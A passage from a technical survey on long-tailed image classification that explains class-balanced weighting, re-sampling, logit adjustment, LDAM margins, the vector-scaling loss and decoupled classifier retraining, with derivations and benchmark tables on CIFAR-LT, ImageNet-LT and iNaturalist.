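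$$E_n = E_{n-1} + 1 - \frac{E_{n-1}}{V} = 1 + \beta E_{n-1}, \qquad \beta = \frac{V-1}{V}$$

Since $E_1 = 1$, repeating this step gives $E_n = 1 + \beta + \dots + \beta^{n-1}$, a geometric series with the sum

$$E_n = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}$$

This is the effective number of images. It approaches $V = 1/(1-\beta)$ as $n$ grows. The loss weight of a class is proportional to $1/E_n$. For the largest and smallest classes of ImageNet-LT, the formula gives:

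| $\beta$ | Effective number for 1,280 images | Effective number for 5 images | Weight of smallest class ÷ weight of largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.9 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 722 | 4.99 | 145 |
| 0.9999 | 1,202 | 5.00 | 240 |
| approaching 1 | 1,280 | 5 | 256 |

With $\beta = 0.999$, the weight ratio falls from 256 to about 145. Changing $\beta$ thus adjusts the weights smoothly between equal (at $\beta = 0$) and inverse-frequency. In principle $V$ should differ between classes, because some are more varied than others. Cui and colleagues had no way to measure it and used one value for the whole dataset. A class of near-identical images therefore gets the same weight as a varied class of equal size.

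At an imbalance factor of 100, the class-balanced loss lowered the reported error from 29.6% to 25.4% on CIFAR-10-LT and from 61.7% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100-LT. On iNaturalist 2018, it lowered the error of a 50-layer network from 42.9% to 38.9%, close to the 38.6% of a 152-layer network with ordinary training.

Class weights probably account for only part of these gains. Each CIFAR figure is the lowest error among 20 combinations of loss function, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which favours the new method over a single run of ordinary training. The iNaturalist result combines class weights with focal loss. The same combination lowered the error on full ImageNet from 23.9% to 22.7%, although ImageNet's classes are so similar in size that their weights are nearly equal.

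The effect of $\beta$ differed between the two datasets. On CIFAR-10-LT, weights close to inverse frequency worked best. On CIFAR-100-LT with softmax cross-entropy, $\beta = 0.9999$ lowered the error from 44.3% to 42.9% at an imbalance factor of 10, but raised it from 61.7% to 66.0% at 100 and from 65.2% to 74.5% at 200. Inverse-frequency weights similarly hurt performance in Wang and colleagues' experiments, described earlier. Cui and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that narrower classes have fewer distinct appearances and therefore need a smaller $\beta$. The smallest classes of CIFAR-100-LT also have a tenth as many images as those of CIFAR-10-LT at the same imbalance factor, so scarcity could also explain the difference.

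### Why weights can lose their effect

Loss weights matter most when a model cannot classify every training image correctly and reducing errors on one class increases errors on another. An overparameterised network avoids this trade-off because it can separate the training classes perfectly.

The simplest case is a linear classifier for two classes. Let its weight vector have length $s$, and let $m_i$ be the margin of image $i$ when that length is 1. Once the classifier gets every training image right, the weighted loss on image $i$ is approximately

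$$c_i\, e^{-s m_i} = e^{-(s m_i - \log c_i)}$$

A weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing $s m_i$ by $\log 256 \approx 5.5$. This reduction is fixed, but $s$ keeps growing because longer weight vectors always lower the loss on separable data. Suppose one image has a margin of 1 and a weight of 1, and another has a margin of 1.5 and a weight of 256. Their losses are equal when $s$ is about 11. At $s = 30$, the second image's loss is about 13,000 times smaller than the first's.

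When the classes are linearly separable, the images nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient, whatever their weights. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on such data converges to the direction of the maximum-margin boundary, which leaves the widest gap to the nearest training points on either side. That boundary depends only on where the points lie, so reweighting or copying a point does not move it, but removing one can. The effect of adding a constant to a logit in the loss also fades during training, whereas the effect of multiplying the logit by a constant does not.

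In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested whether this also happens in deep networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. They trained the network with each weighting for 1,000 epochs from nine random starting points and tracked how many test images it labelled as dogs.

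Early in training, this share depended strongly on the weights. After 1,000 epochs it showed no clear relation to them, and test accuracy was between 80% and 85% for all the networks without regularisation. The convergence was slow and began long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy.

L2 regularisation (weight decay), a penalty that keeps $s$ from growing without limit, restored some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, has no such penalty and restored none of it. In a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of intermediate layers, some effect of the class weights also remained after 1,000 epochs. This effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed the batch normalisation, but they could not establish why.

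In an experiment closer to the long-tailed problem, they removed some of the training images of one class and reduced the loss weight of the other class by the same factor. The trained network still assigned more test images to the larger class, so reweighting did not offset the effect of removing images.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account. For a linear classifier on separable data, they proved that after $t$ steps the distance from the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times

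$$\frac{\log N + D_{\text{KL}}(p^* \,\Vert\, c) + B}{\gamma^* \log t}$$

Here $\gamma^*$ is the largest possible margin, $c$ is the vector of image weights scaled to add up to 1, and $B$ limits the size of the weights. The vector $p^*$ describes how much each training point determines the maximum-margin boundary, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much $c$ differs from $p^*$. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect the speed of convergence but not its end point. Convergence is also very slow, since going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound.

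Xu and colleagues showed that, for ReLU networks without bias terms, the best solution approaches the same maximum margin as regularisation shrinks to zero, whatever bounded weights are given to the training examples. The example weights still affect the result if the model cannot separate the data, if training stops early or if regularisation is strong.

Networks for long-tailed data usually have both weight decay and batch normalisation, and they typically train for 90 to 200 epochs, so the loss weights should keep some influence. Experiments by Cui and colleagues confirm this, as the choice of $\beta$ changed the error by more than 12 points in some settings. On CIFAR-100-LT, though, strong weights were mostly harmful. Deferred reweighting avoids some of this harm by applying the weights only in the last part of training.

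### Repetition without new variety

In CIFAR-100-LT, class-balanced sampling draws each image of a five-image class about 22 times per epoch, or more than 4,000 times over 200 epochs. Random crops and flips change the images slightly, but the same five objects still appear against the same five backgrounds. If four of the five images show water, the class appears with water thousands of times during training.

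In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023) argue that the effect of re-sampling depends on how much irrelevant content the images contain. They compared uniform sampling ($q=1$) with class-balanced sampling ($q=0$) on four long-tailed datasets, including versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with an imbalance factor of 100. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

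| Dataset | All classes, uniform | All classes, balanced | Rarest classes, uniform | Rarest classes, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-LT | 65.8 | 90.8 | 0.0 | 77.7 |
| Fashion-LT | 45.6 | 80.5 | 0.0 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 39.1 | 34.1 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet-LT | 35.0 | 37.6 | 4.7 | 16.7 |

They also tried a third method, which learns the features with uniform sampling and then retrains only the final classifier with class-balanced sampling. On MNIST-LT and Fashion-LT, class-balanced sampling throughout training did much better than this third method. Since both methods train the final classifier with class-balanced sampling, the advantage must come from better features. On CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT, retraining only the classifier worked best.

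The gains on the two simple datasets are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use, because Shi and colleagues reduced the features there to two dimensions to plot them and trained for only eight epochs. The 0% for the rarest classes reflects these restrictions as well as the imbalance. Thrampoulidis and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained in the ordinary way for much longer, recognised most minority digits at the same imbalance factor.

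To test the role of irrelevant content, Shi and colleagues added colour to MNIST-LT. They gave each image in the five head classes one of ten colours at random, and each tail class a single colour. On plain MNIST-LT, class-balanced sampling had raised tail accuracy without lowering head accuracy. On the coloured version, it did worse than uniform sampling on both head and tail classes. This fits the idea that repetition teaches the network to rely on colour. However, Shi and colleagues had also mislabelled a quarter of the coloured images, and repeating mislabelled tail images could account for part of the drop.

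Maps of the image regions behind each prediction suggest a similar problem in CIFAR-100-LT. Class-balanced sampling repeated tail-class images that showed people next to vehicles, and the network then also responded to people in head-class images. The repetition had changed features that all classes share.

If missing variety is the problem, new backgrounds should help. Shi and colleagues cut backgrounds out of head-class images and blended them into the resampled images. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, their full method reached 45.8% accuracy overall and 18.2% on Few classes, compared with 41.2% and 10.7% without the added backgrounds.

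### Tests from 2026 and the place of both methods as baselines

*Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (Yuan, 2026) compared uniform, square-root, class-balanced and progressively balanced sampling on CIFAR-100-LT. For each of three random seeds, all four methods used the same training images and the same initial 32-layer network.

At an imbalance factor of 100, class-balanced sampling lowered accuracy in every group, including the tail classes. At a factor of 50, it lowered accuracy only on the head and medium classes. Progressively balanced sampling at a factor of 100 raised tail accuracy from 10.8% to 13.5%, with an increase in each of the three seeds. Its overall accuracy of 40.0% was indistinguishable from uniform sampling's 39.7%.

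Yuan attributes the failure of class-balanced sampling to overfitting on heavily repeated images. The average gradient over five images is a poor estimate of the average over all possible images of a class. At an imbalance factor of 100, class-balanced sampling increases the influence of this estimate 22-fold and, by Yuan's formula, the variance it contributes about 470-fold.

These results are compatible with those of Buda and colleagues. Oversampling helped on CIFAR-10 when the smallest classes had at least 100 images, while class-balanced sampling hurt on CIFAR-100-LT when the smallest classes had five. The number of images in the smallest classes cannot be the only factor, because ImageNet-LT's smallest classes also have five, and Shi and colleagues found that class-balanced sampling raised accuracy there.

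Resampling and reweighting are now weak baselines when used throughout training. In Shi and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, ordinary training reached 38.3% accuracy and class-balanced focal loss reached 39.6%. Using class-balanced sampling only in the last part of training gave 41.6%, and a method that combines contrastive learning with a correction for class size gave 51.9%.

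Researchers still develop new weighting schemes, mostly as additions to other methods. Wang and colleagues derive loss weights from neural collapse and report that adding these weights to several existing methods raises accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT. *Class Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long Tailed Learning* (2026) bases each image's weight on its class and the network's confidence in the correct answer.

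Using two balancing methods together can overcorrect for class imbalance. Shi and colleagues reached 47.2% overall accuracy by combining their borrowed backgrounds with logit adjustment, which corrects the logits for the label prior. Adding class-balanced sampling raised accuracy on Few classes from 26.1% to 31.4%, but lowered it on Many classes from 62.4% to 48.7% and reduced overall accuracy to 45.0%.

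Class-balanced sampling is more useful when it cannot alter the features. In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) first trained a whole network with Balanced Softmax, a loss that includes the label prior. They then froze the features and retrained only the final classifier on batches that had the same number of images from each class they contained. Accuracy on Few classes rose by 5.2 points on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, 6.9 on ImageNet-LT and 9.8 on Places-LT, although overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT fell. Terven and colleagues recommend this simple retraining as a control for more complex methods, so that researchers do not credit a new technique with gains that retraining the final classifier on balanced batches could have produced.

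## Adjusting logits and margins by class frequency

Resampling and reweighting change how much each class contributes to training. Other methods adjust the logits directly, using a number that depends on class size, which is either added to the logit or multiplied by it. The simplest version needs no extra training.

### Subtracting the log prior after training

The logits of a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy include the log label prior, as Bayes' rule showed earlier. Logit adjustment takes it out again. The classifier predicts the class with the highest value of

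$$z_y - \tau\log\pi_y$$

where $\tau$ is normally 1. Researchers had used this correction for two-class problems since about 2000. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, applied it to deep networks trained on long-tailed images.

Suppose a dataset has three classes with 1,280, 100 and 5 training images, and a network gives an image the logits 5, 2 and 1.

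| | Largest class | Middle class | Smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1,280 | 100 | 5 |
| Logit | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Log prior | −0.08 | −2.63 | −5.62 |
| Adjusted logit | 5.1 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Adjusted probability | 16% | 10% | 74% |

With $\tau=1$, logit adjustment selects the class whose predicted probability is highest relative to its label prior. Here it predicts the smallest class, whose original probability of 1.7% is almost five times its 0.36% share of the training images. The largest class's original probability of 93.6% is barely above its 92.4% share.

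This is exact only if the network's outputs equal the true class probabilities for the training mix, which *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls the calibration assumption. Deep networks often violate it because they are overconfident. If the network in the example doubled its logits to 10, 4 and 2, subtracting the log priors would give 10.1, 6.6 and 7.6, and the largest class would win again. Setting $\tau=2$ gives 10.2, 9.3 and 13.2, which restores the right order. Using a larger $\tau$ has the same effect as first dividing all the logits by $\tau$ to make the network less confident.

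Multiplying logits after training is less reliable than adding to them. Menon and colleagues and *Class-attribute Priors* (2024) both point out that no positive factor can lift a rare class with a logit of −1 above a common class with a logit of 2. Rescaling the weight vectors by their lengths is also sensitive to the choice of optimiser. Menon and colleagues found that the lengths grew with class size when they trained with momentum, a standard form of gradient descent, but not when they used Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Logit adjustment doesn't depend on these lengths because it uses the class counts directly.

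### Putting the log prior into the loss

The correction can also go into the training loss:

$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_y+\log\pi_y)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j+\log\pi_j)} = -\log\frac{n_y\exp(z_y)}{\sum_j n_j\exp(z_j)}$$

At test time the classifier uses $z_y$ alone. Menon and colleagues call the left-hand form the logit-adjusted loss. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, derived the right-hand form and called it Balanced Softmax. The two are identical when $\tau=1$, because the total number of images cancels.

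It may seem odd to add the log prior when the aim is to remove it. But training fits the sum $z_y+\log\pi_y$ to the class probabilities in the training data. With unlimited data, the difference between two of these sums therefore approaches

$$(z_a+\log\pi_a)-(z_b+\log\pi_b)=\log\frac{P(x\mid a)}{P(x\mid b)}+\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}$$

The prior terms cancel, leaving $z_a-z_b=\log\left(P(x\mid a)/P(x\mid b)\right)$. The fixed term in the loss accounts for class frequency, so the network only has to learn the evidence in the image. The class with the highest $z_y$ is the one under which the image is most likely, which makes it the best choice on a balanced test set. Subtracting the log prior after this kind of training would correct for class frequency twice.

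Menon and colleagues express this result as Fisher consistency. A loss is Fisher consistent for balanced error if any classifier that minimises its expected value, given unlimited data and complete freedom in the choice of scores, also minimises the average of the per-class error rates. They proved this property for a whole family of losses. For any positive numbers $\delta_y$, the loss

$$\frac{\delta_y}{\pi_y}\log\Big[1+\sum_{j\neq y}\frac{\delta_j}{\delta_y}\exp(z_j-z_y)\Big]$$

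is consistent. Choosing $\delta_y=\pi_y$ gives the logit-adjusted loss, and choosing $\delta_y=1$ gives cross-entropy with inverse-frequency weights. Those weights often lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT, so consistency does not guarantee good results with few images and an overparameterised network.

Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, showed that the logit-adjusted loss is inconsistent for any $\tau$ other than 1. They also derived worst-case bounds on the excess balanced error that can remain when a loss is close to its minimum. For the logit-adjusted loss, the bound grows at least in proportion to $1/\pi_{\min}$, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the label prior of the smallest class. For a family of losses that combine inverse-frequency weights with class-dependent scaling of the logits, the bound grows with $1/\sqrt{\pi_{\min}}$.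 In ImageNet-LT, these factors are about 23,000 and 150, respectively. In experiments on datasets of small images, both the weighted family and a generalised form of logit adjustment outperformed the original logit-adjusted loss, with the weighted family slightly ahead under severe imbalance.

### Gains from logit adjustment

Menon and colleagues compared the two versions on four benchmarks. The table gives balanced error in per cent, averaged over five runs.

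| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2 | 61.6 | 53.1 | 38.7 |
| Adjustment after training, $\tau=1$ | 22.6 | 58.2 | 49.7 | 34.0 |
| Adjustment after training, best $\tau$ | 19.1 | 57.9 | 49.6 | 33.8 |
| Adjustment in the loss, $\tau=1$ | 22.3 | 56.1 | 48.9 | 33.6 |

Most of the gain comes from correcting the network after training. Tuning $\tau$ made a large difference only on CIFAR-10-LT. The "best $\tau$" row is optimistic because it shows the most favourable value.

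In theory, adjusting logits during training and adjusting them afterward should often give the same classifier. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) treats training with logit adjustment as equivalent to ordinary training followed by a shift of the biases. In a deep network, however, the added terms change the path of training and can lead to different features. In *Disentangling Label Distribution for Long-tailed Visual Recognition*, Hong, Han and colleagues (2020) found that neither method was consistently better. On ImageNet-LT, Balanced Softmax, which adjusts logits during training, scored 51.4% after 90 epochs, while adjustment after training scored 48.9%. After 180 epochs, Balanced Softmax scored 52.1% and adjustment after training scored 52.8%.

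The benefit of Balanced Softmax grows with imbalance. In Ren and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10-LT, it raised accuracy from 90.0% to 90.9% at an imbalance factor of 10 and from 71.2% to 79.0% at 200. On CIFAR-100-LT, the gains were 1.2 and 4.9 points. Some bias remains, since Terven and colleagues further raised accuracy on Few classes by retraining the classifier.

One possible reason is that the prior a network has learned differs from the class frequencies. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates this prior from the average probability that the trained model gives each class, and corrects for it. Adding the correction to existing long-tailed methods raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 points on ImageNet-LT and by 0.4 to 1.7 points on iNaturalist 2018.

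Ren and colleagues also analysed why Balanced Softmax can do badly with class-balanced sampling. Near the end of training, the two together weight classes roughly by $1/n_y^2$ instead of $1/n_y$. When they trained the classifier separately from the features at an imbalance factor of 200, adding class-balanced sampling lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT from 45.1% to 42.0% but raised it on CIFAR-10-LT from 78.6% to 80.6%.

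### Larger margins for rare classes

Logit adjustment corrects for the difference between training and test class proportions. Cao, Wei and colleagues introduced the LDAM loss in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* to address the greater uncertainty of learning from few images.

Let $\gamma_j$ be the smallest margin of any training image in class $j$, again measured as the lead of the correct logit. If the classifier gets every training image right, then with high probability the test error of class $j$ is at most a constant times

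$$\frac{1}{\gamma_j}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{n_j}}+\frac{\log N}{\sqrt{n_j}}$$

where $\kappa$ measures the complexity of the model. This is a generalisation bound, a limit on the error on new images. A larger margin lowers it, and a smaller class needs a larger margin to reach the same value.

With two classes, moving the decision boundary towards one class takes from that class's margin what it adds to the other's, so $\gamma_1+\gamma_2$ stays fixed. The best position minimises

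$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}}$$

At the minimum, a small shift of the boundary raises one term as much as it lowers the other. This requires $\gamma_1^2\sqrt{n_1}=\gamma_2^2\sqrt{n_2}$, so each margin is proportional to $n_j^{-1/4}$. A class with 5 images should have a margin four times as large as that of a class with 1,280, because $256^{1/4}=4$.

LDAM encourages such margins by subtracting a number from the correct logit during training:

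$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_y-\Delta_y)}{\exp(z_y-\Delta_y)+\sum_{j\neq y}\exp(z_j)},\qquad \Delta_y=\frac{k}{n_y^{1/4}}$$

The user tunes the constant $k$, and LDAM makes this easier by fixing the lengths of the feature and weight vectors at 1.

The derivation covers only two classes, and Cao and colleagues extend the rule to many classes by analogy. They also note that a tighter type of bound would give an exponent of −1/3. Ren and colleagues used the same kind of bound to derive a version of Balanced Softmax that raises class counts to the power 1/4. On CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, this version reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for ordinary training and 83.1% for standard Balanced Softmax. These results suggest that the bound is too loose to determine the best exponent.

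LDAM is also not Fisher consistent, because its margin depends only on the correct class. It gives a five-image class the same margin against another five-image class as against a 1,280-image class. Logit adjustment sets each pair's margin to $\log(n_j/n_y)$, which is 0 in the first case and about 5.5 in the second.

### Deferred reweighting

Cao and colleagues combined LDAM with a schedule called deferred reweighting. The network first trains with equal weights on all images, then with higher loss weights for rare classes after the last large cut in the learning rate. On CIFAR, this change came at epoch 160.

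The schedule protects the features from early reweighting. Cao and colleagues took networks from just before the learning rate was cut and used a large balanced dataset to train linear classifiers on their features. Features from ordinary training gave better results than features from reweighting or resampling. The smaller steps of the second stage can then move the decision boundaries without changing the features much. Cao and colleagues could not fully explain in theory why the schedule works.

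The table gives their error rates in per cent, with an imbalance factor of 100 for the CIFAR datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.6 | 61.7 | 42.9 |
| Cross-entropy with deferred reweighting | – | – | 36.3 |
| LDAM | 26.7 | 60.4 | 35.4 |
| Equal margins with deferred reweighting | 24.9 | 59.5 | – |
| LDAM with deferred reweighting | 23.0 | 58.0 | 32.0 |

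Margins that depend on class size lowered the error by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10-LT and 1.5 on CIFAR-100-LT, compared with equal margins under the same schedule. Much of the total gain therefore comes from the schedule and from using any margin. On iNaturalist, deferred reweighting alone lowered the error by 6.6 points.

Margins and logit adjustment can complement each other. When Menon and colleagues added an LDAM-style margin to their logit-adjusted loss, the error fell from 33.6% to 31.6% on iNaturalist but rose from 48.9% to 51.3% on ImageNet-LT.

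### The vector-scaling loss

Additive corrections have the same weakness as loss weights in a network that keeps training after it has classified every training image correctly. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, studied this stage with a loss that includes all three kinds of correction:

$$-\omega_y\log\frac{\exp(\Delta_y z_y+\iota_y)}{\sum_j\exp(\Delta_j z_j+\iota_j)}$$

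Here $\omega_y$ is a loss weight, $\iota_y$ is an additive term, and $\Delta_y$ is now a factor that multiplies the logit. This is the vector-scaling loss. Setting every $\Delta_y$ and $\omega_y$ to 1 and every $\iota_y$ to $\log\pi_y$ gives the logit-adjusted loss.

Their theorem covers a linear classifier for two linearly separable classes. With $s$ again the length of the weight vector and $m$ an image's margin at length 1, the two-class loss late in training is approximately

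$$\exp\left(-(\Delta_y s m-\iota_y-\log\omega_y)\right)$$

The additive term therefore fades as $s$ grows, just as the loss weight does, but the factor $\Delta_y$ does not. Kini and colleagues proved that if a limit on the length of the weight vector rises without bound, the direction of the best classifier converges to one that depends only on the data and the ratio of the two factors. In this limit, the margins satisfy

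$$\frac{\text{minority margin}}{\text{majority margin}}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{majority}}}{\Delta_{\text{minority}}}$$

A minority factor of 0.5 and a majority factor of 1 give the minority class twice the margin of the majority class. Loss weights and additive terms do not affect the limiting boundary.

The same small factor harms the minority class at the start of training. When all scores are zero, the gradient for an image is proportional to $\omega_y\Delta_y$, so a factor of 0.5 halves the influence of minority images, as a loss weight of 0.5 would. An additive term can counter this by increasing the minority gradient, so Kini and colleagues use additive terms to help early in training and multiplicative factors to set the final boundary.

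For deep networks, they set $\Delta_y=(n_y/n_{\max})^\gamma$ and $\iota_y=\tau\log\pi_y$. On CIFAR-10-LT with $\gamma=0.15$, a network trained with only the multiplicative factors reached about 93% training accuracy after 200 epochs. Including the additive terms raised this to about 97% and improved test accuracy. After 300 epochs, test accuracy was nearly the same with and without the additive terms, consistent with the theory. But they list $\tau=-0.5$ for this test, and ordinary logit adjustment uses the opposite sign. The result shows that additive terms can speed up training, but not that the usual correction does so.

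The next table gives their accuracy in per cent on a balanced test set after training at an imbalance factor of 100. In the step versions, half the classes are large and half are small.

| Method | CIFAR-10, long-tailed | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-100, long-tailed | CIFAR-100, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.9 | 62.7 | 38.8 | 39.5 |
| LDAM with deferred reweighting | 77.0 | 76.9 | 42.0 | 45.4 |
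| Additive terms only | 80.8 | 78.2 | 42.9 | 45.7 |
| Multiplicative factors only | 79.6 | 73.3 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Vector-scaling loss | 80.8 | 79.1 | 43.5 | 46.5 |

Combining the two corrections gained at most 0.9 points over using the better one alone. Kini and colleagues chose the settings on the same balanced images they used for testing. This favours the combined loss because it includes each single correction as a special case.

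Additive terms alone beat multiplicative factors alone on all four datasets, although the theorem implies that the additive terms are irrelevant in the limit. These networks were trained for a limited time and with regularisation, so they had probably not reached that limit. The theorem also assumes separable data. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information* that this assumption often fails when even the minority class has many examples, as in fraud detection. In their simulation with 200 minority and 100,000 majority examples, a restricted form of the vector-scaling loss learned the same linear boundary as cross-entropy.

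### The trade-off between head and tail classes

Correcting a trained network moves its decision boundaries without improving its features. The network then misclassifies some head-class images that it had classified correctly before. Hong and colleagues measured this tradeoff by testing the same networks with and without the correction.

| Dataset and method | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
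| Places-LT, ordinary | 46.4 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 31.5 |
| Places-LT, adjusted | 43.0 | 39.1 | 29.6 | 38.7 |
| ImageNet-LT, ordinary | 68.1 | 41.9 | 14.4 | 48.2 |
| ImageNet-LT, adjusted | 63.9 | 49.1 | 34.3 | 52.8 |

On ImageNet-LT after 180 epochs, the correction lowered accuracy on Many classes by 4.2 points and raised it on Few classes by 19.9. This is a good trade if every class counts equally, but it can be a bad one if most of the images in use belong to head classes.

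The correction also assumes that $P(x\mid y)$, the distribution of images within each class, is the same in training and testing. If a rare animal appears only in snow in the training images but mostly in forests at test time, a larger logit for its class does not teach the network to recognise it in forests. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions this assumption for tail classes, whose test images remain widely spread in feature space. Even when the true distributions match, five training images show only a small sample of how a class can look. Logit adjustment raises the class's score by the same amount for every image, whether or not the network has learned useful evidence for that class.

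Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022) proved in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* that, in a linear model with a spurious correlation, additive corrections can fail on a minority group where a tuned vector-scaling loss succeeds.

### When the test frequencies are not balanced

Subtracting the log prior is right for a balanced test set. For any other known class proportions, Hong and colleagues replace the training prior with the test prior:

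$$z_y-\log\pi_y^{\text{train}}+\log\pi_y^{\text{test}}$$

If the training and test priors are equal, the terms cancel and the original classifier needs no adjustment. A classifier trained with Balanced Softmax needs only the log test prior added to its logits.

Hong and colleagues also proposed a training method called LADE (label distribution disentangling). It adds a penalty to Balanced Softmax that pushes each logit towards $\log\left(P(x\mid y)/P(x)\right)$, where $P(x)$ is the distribution of images when all classes are equally common. Balanced Softmax constrains only the differences between logits, but this penalty also constrains their absolute level. The user can then add the log test prior to the logits without retraining.

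To test these corrections, they made uneven versions of the ImageNet-LT test set. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the balanced set and for two sets with an imbalance factor of 50.

| Method | Mostly head-class images | Balanced | Mostly tail-class images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.3 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| Balanced Softmax | 62.5 | 52.1 | 39.7 |
| Ordinary training, adjusted to the test frequencies | 66.6 | 52.8 | 49.0 |
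| LADE, adjusted to the test frequencies | 67.4 | 53.0 | 50.0 |

Balanced Softmax was less accurate than ordinary training when most test images came from head classes. Adjusting ordinary training to the true class frequencies avoided this drop and raised accuracy by 21 points when most test images came from tail classes. LADE improved on this simpler correction by no more than about a point.

In practice the test frequencies are often unknown, and *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* describes LADE as less practical for this reason. LADE does not estimate the frequencies, and Hong and colleagues supplied the true values. Their results therefore show how much knowing the frequencies helps, but not how well a system would do with estimates.

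Other researchers have developed ways to estimate class frequencies from unlabelled test images. One approach, which Lipton, Wang and Smola published in 2018, uses the classifier's known error rates. Suppose a classifier recognises 60% of rare-class images and mistakes 10% of common-class images for the rare class. If it assigns 35% of a new, unlabelled collection to the rare class, the true rare share $q$ satisfies

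$$0.6q+0.1(1-q)=0.35$$

so $q$ is 50%. With many classes, the same calculation uses a table of how often the classifier confuses each class with every other.

Long-tailed data makes that table hard to measure. ImageNet-LT has 20 validation images per class, so one image changes a class's measured error rate by five percentage points. If the classifier almost never predicts a rare class, its predictions contain little information about how common that class is. Like logit adjustment, the method assumes that images within a class have the same distribution in training and testing, so a change in backgrounds could look like a change in class frequencies.

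## Training the features first and the classifier second

Subtracting the log prior from a trained network's logits raises accuracy on rare classes without changing the features, so part of the failure on those classes must lie in the final classifier. Resampling and reweighting had usually changed the features and the classifier together, so it was unclear whether the gains came from better features or better decision boundaries. To measure how much of the failure came from the classifier, Kang and colleagues trained a whole network, then froze its features and fitted a new classifier on top.

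### Four sampling schemes and four classifiers

In the first stage they trained with ordinary cross-entropy and one of four sampling schemes: natural sampling (every image equally likely), class-balanced, square-root or progressively balanced. At epoch $t$ of $T$, the progressive scheme draws class $j$ with probability

$$p_j(t) = \left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)\frac{n_j}{N} + \frac{t}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{C}$$

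In the second stage they compared four classifiers on the frozen features:

- Classifier retraining (cRT) replaces the final weights with random ones and trains them for about ten epochs with class-balanced sampling.
- The nearest-class-mean classifier averages the training features of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average. It needs no training.
- τ-normalisation keeps the direction of each original weight vector and changes only its length.
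- Learnable weight scaling also keeps the directions, but learns one multiplier per class with class-balanced sampling.

The formula for τ-normalisation is

$$\tilde{w}_y = \frac{w_y}{\lVert w_y\rVert^{\tau}}$$

so the new length is $\lVert w_y\rVert^{1-\tau}$. With $\tau=0$ nothing changes, and with $\tau=1$ all weight vectors have length 1. In the earlier example, the head vector of length 2 won with a score of 1 against the tail vector's 0.87. Setting $\tau=0.5$ shortens the head vector to 1.41 and lowers its score to 0.71, so the tail class wins.

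The best $\tau$ on validation images was 0.7 for ImageNet-LT, 0.3 for iNaturalist 2018 and 0.8 for Places-LT. Choosing $\tau$ on the training images instead lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

### Gains from replacing only the classifier

The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-LT with the 50-layer ResNeXt network. The last four rows all use features from natural sampling.

| Training | Many | Medium | Few | All |
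|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, natural sampling | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Joint, class-balanced | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Joint, square-root | 64.3 | 41.2 | 17.0 | 46.8 |
| Joint, progressively balanced | 61.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 47.2 |
| Nearest class mean | 56.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 | 47.3 |
| Classifier retraining | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |
| τ-normalisation | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 49.4 |
| Learnable weight scaling | 60.2 | 47.2 | 30.3 | 49.9 |

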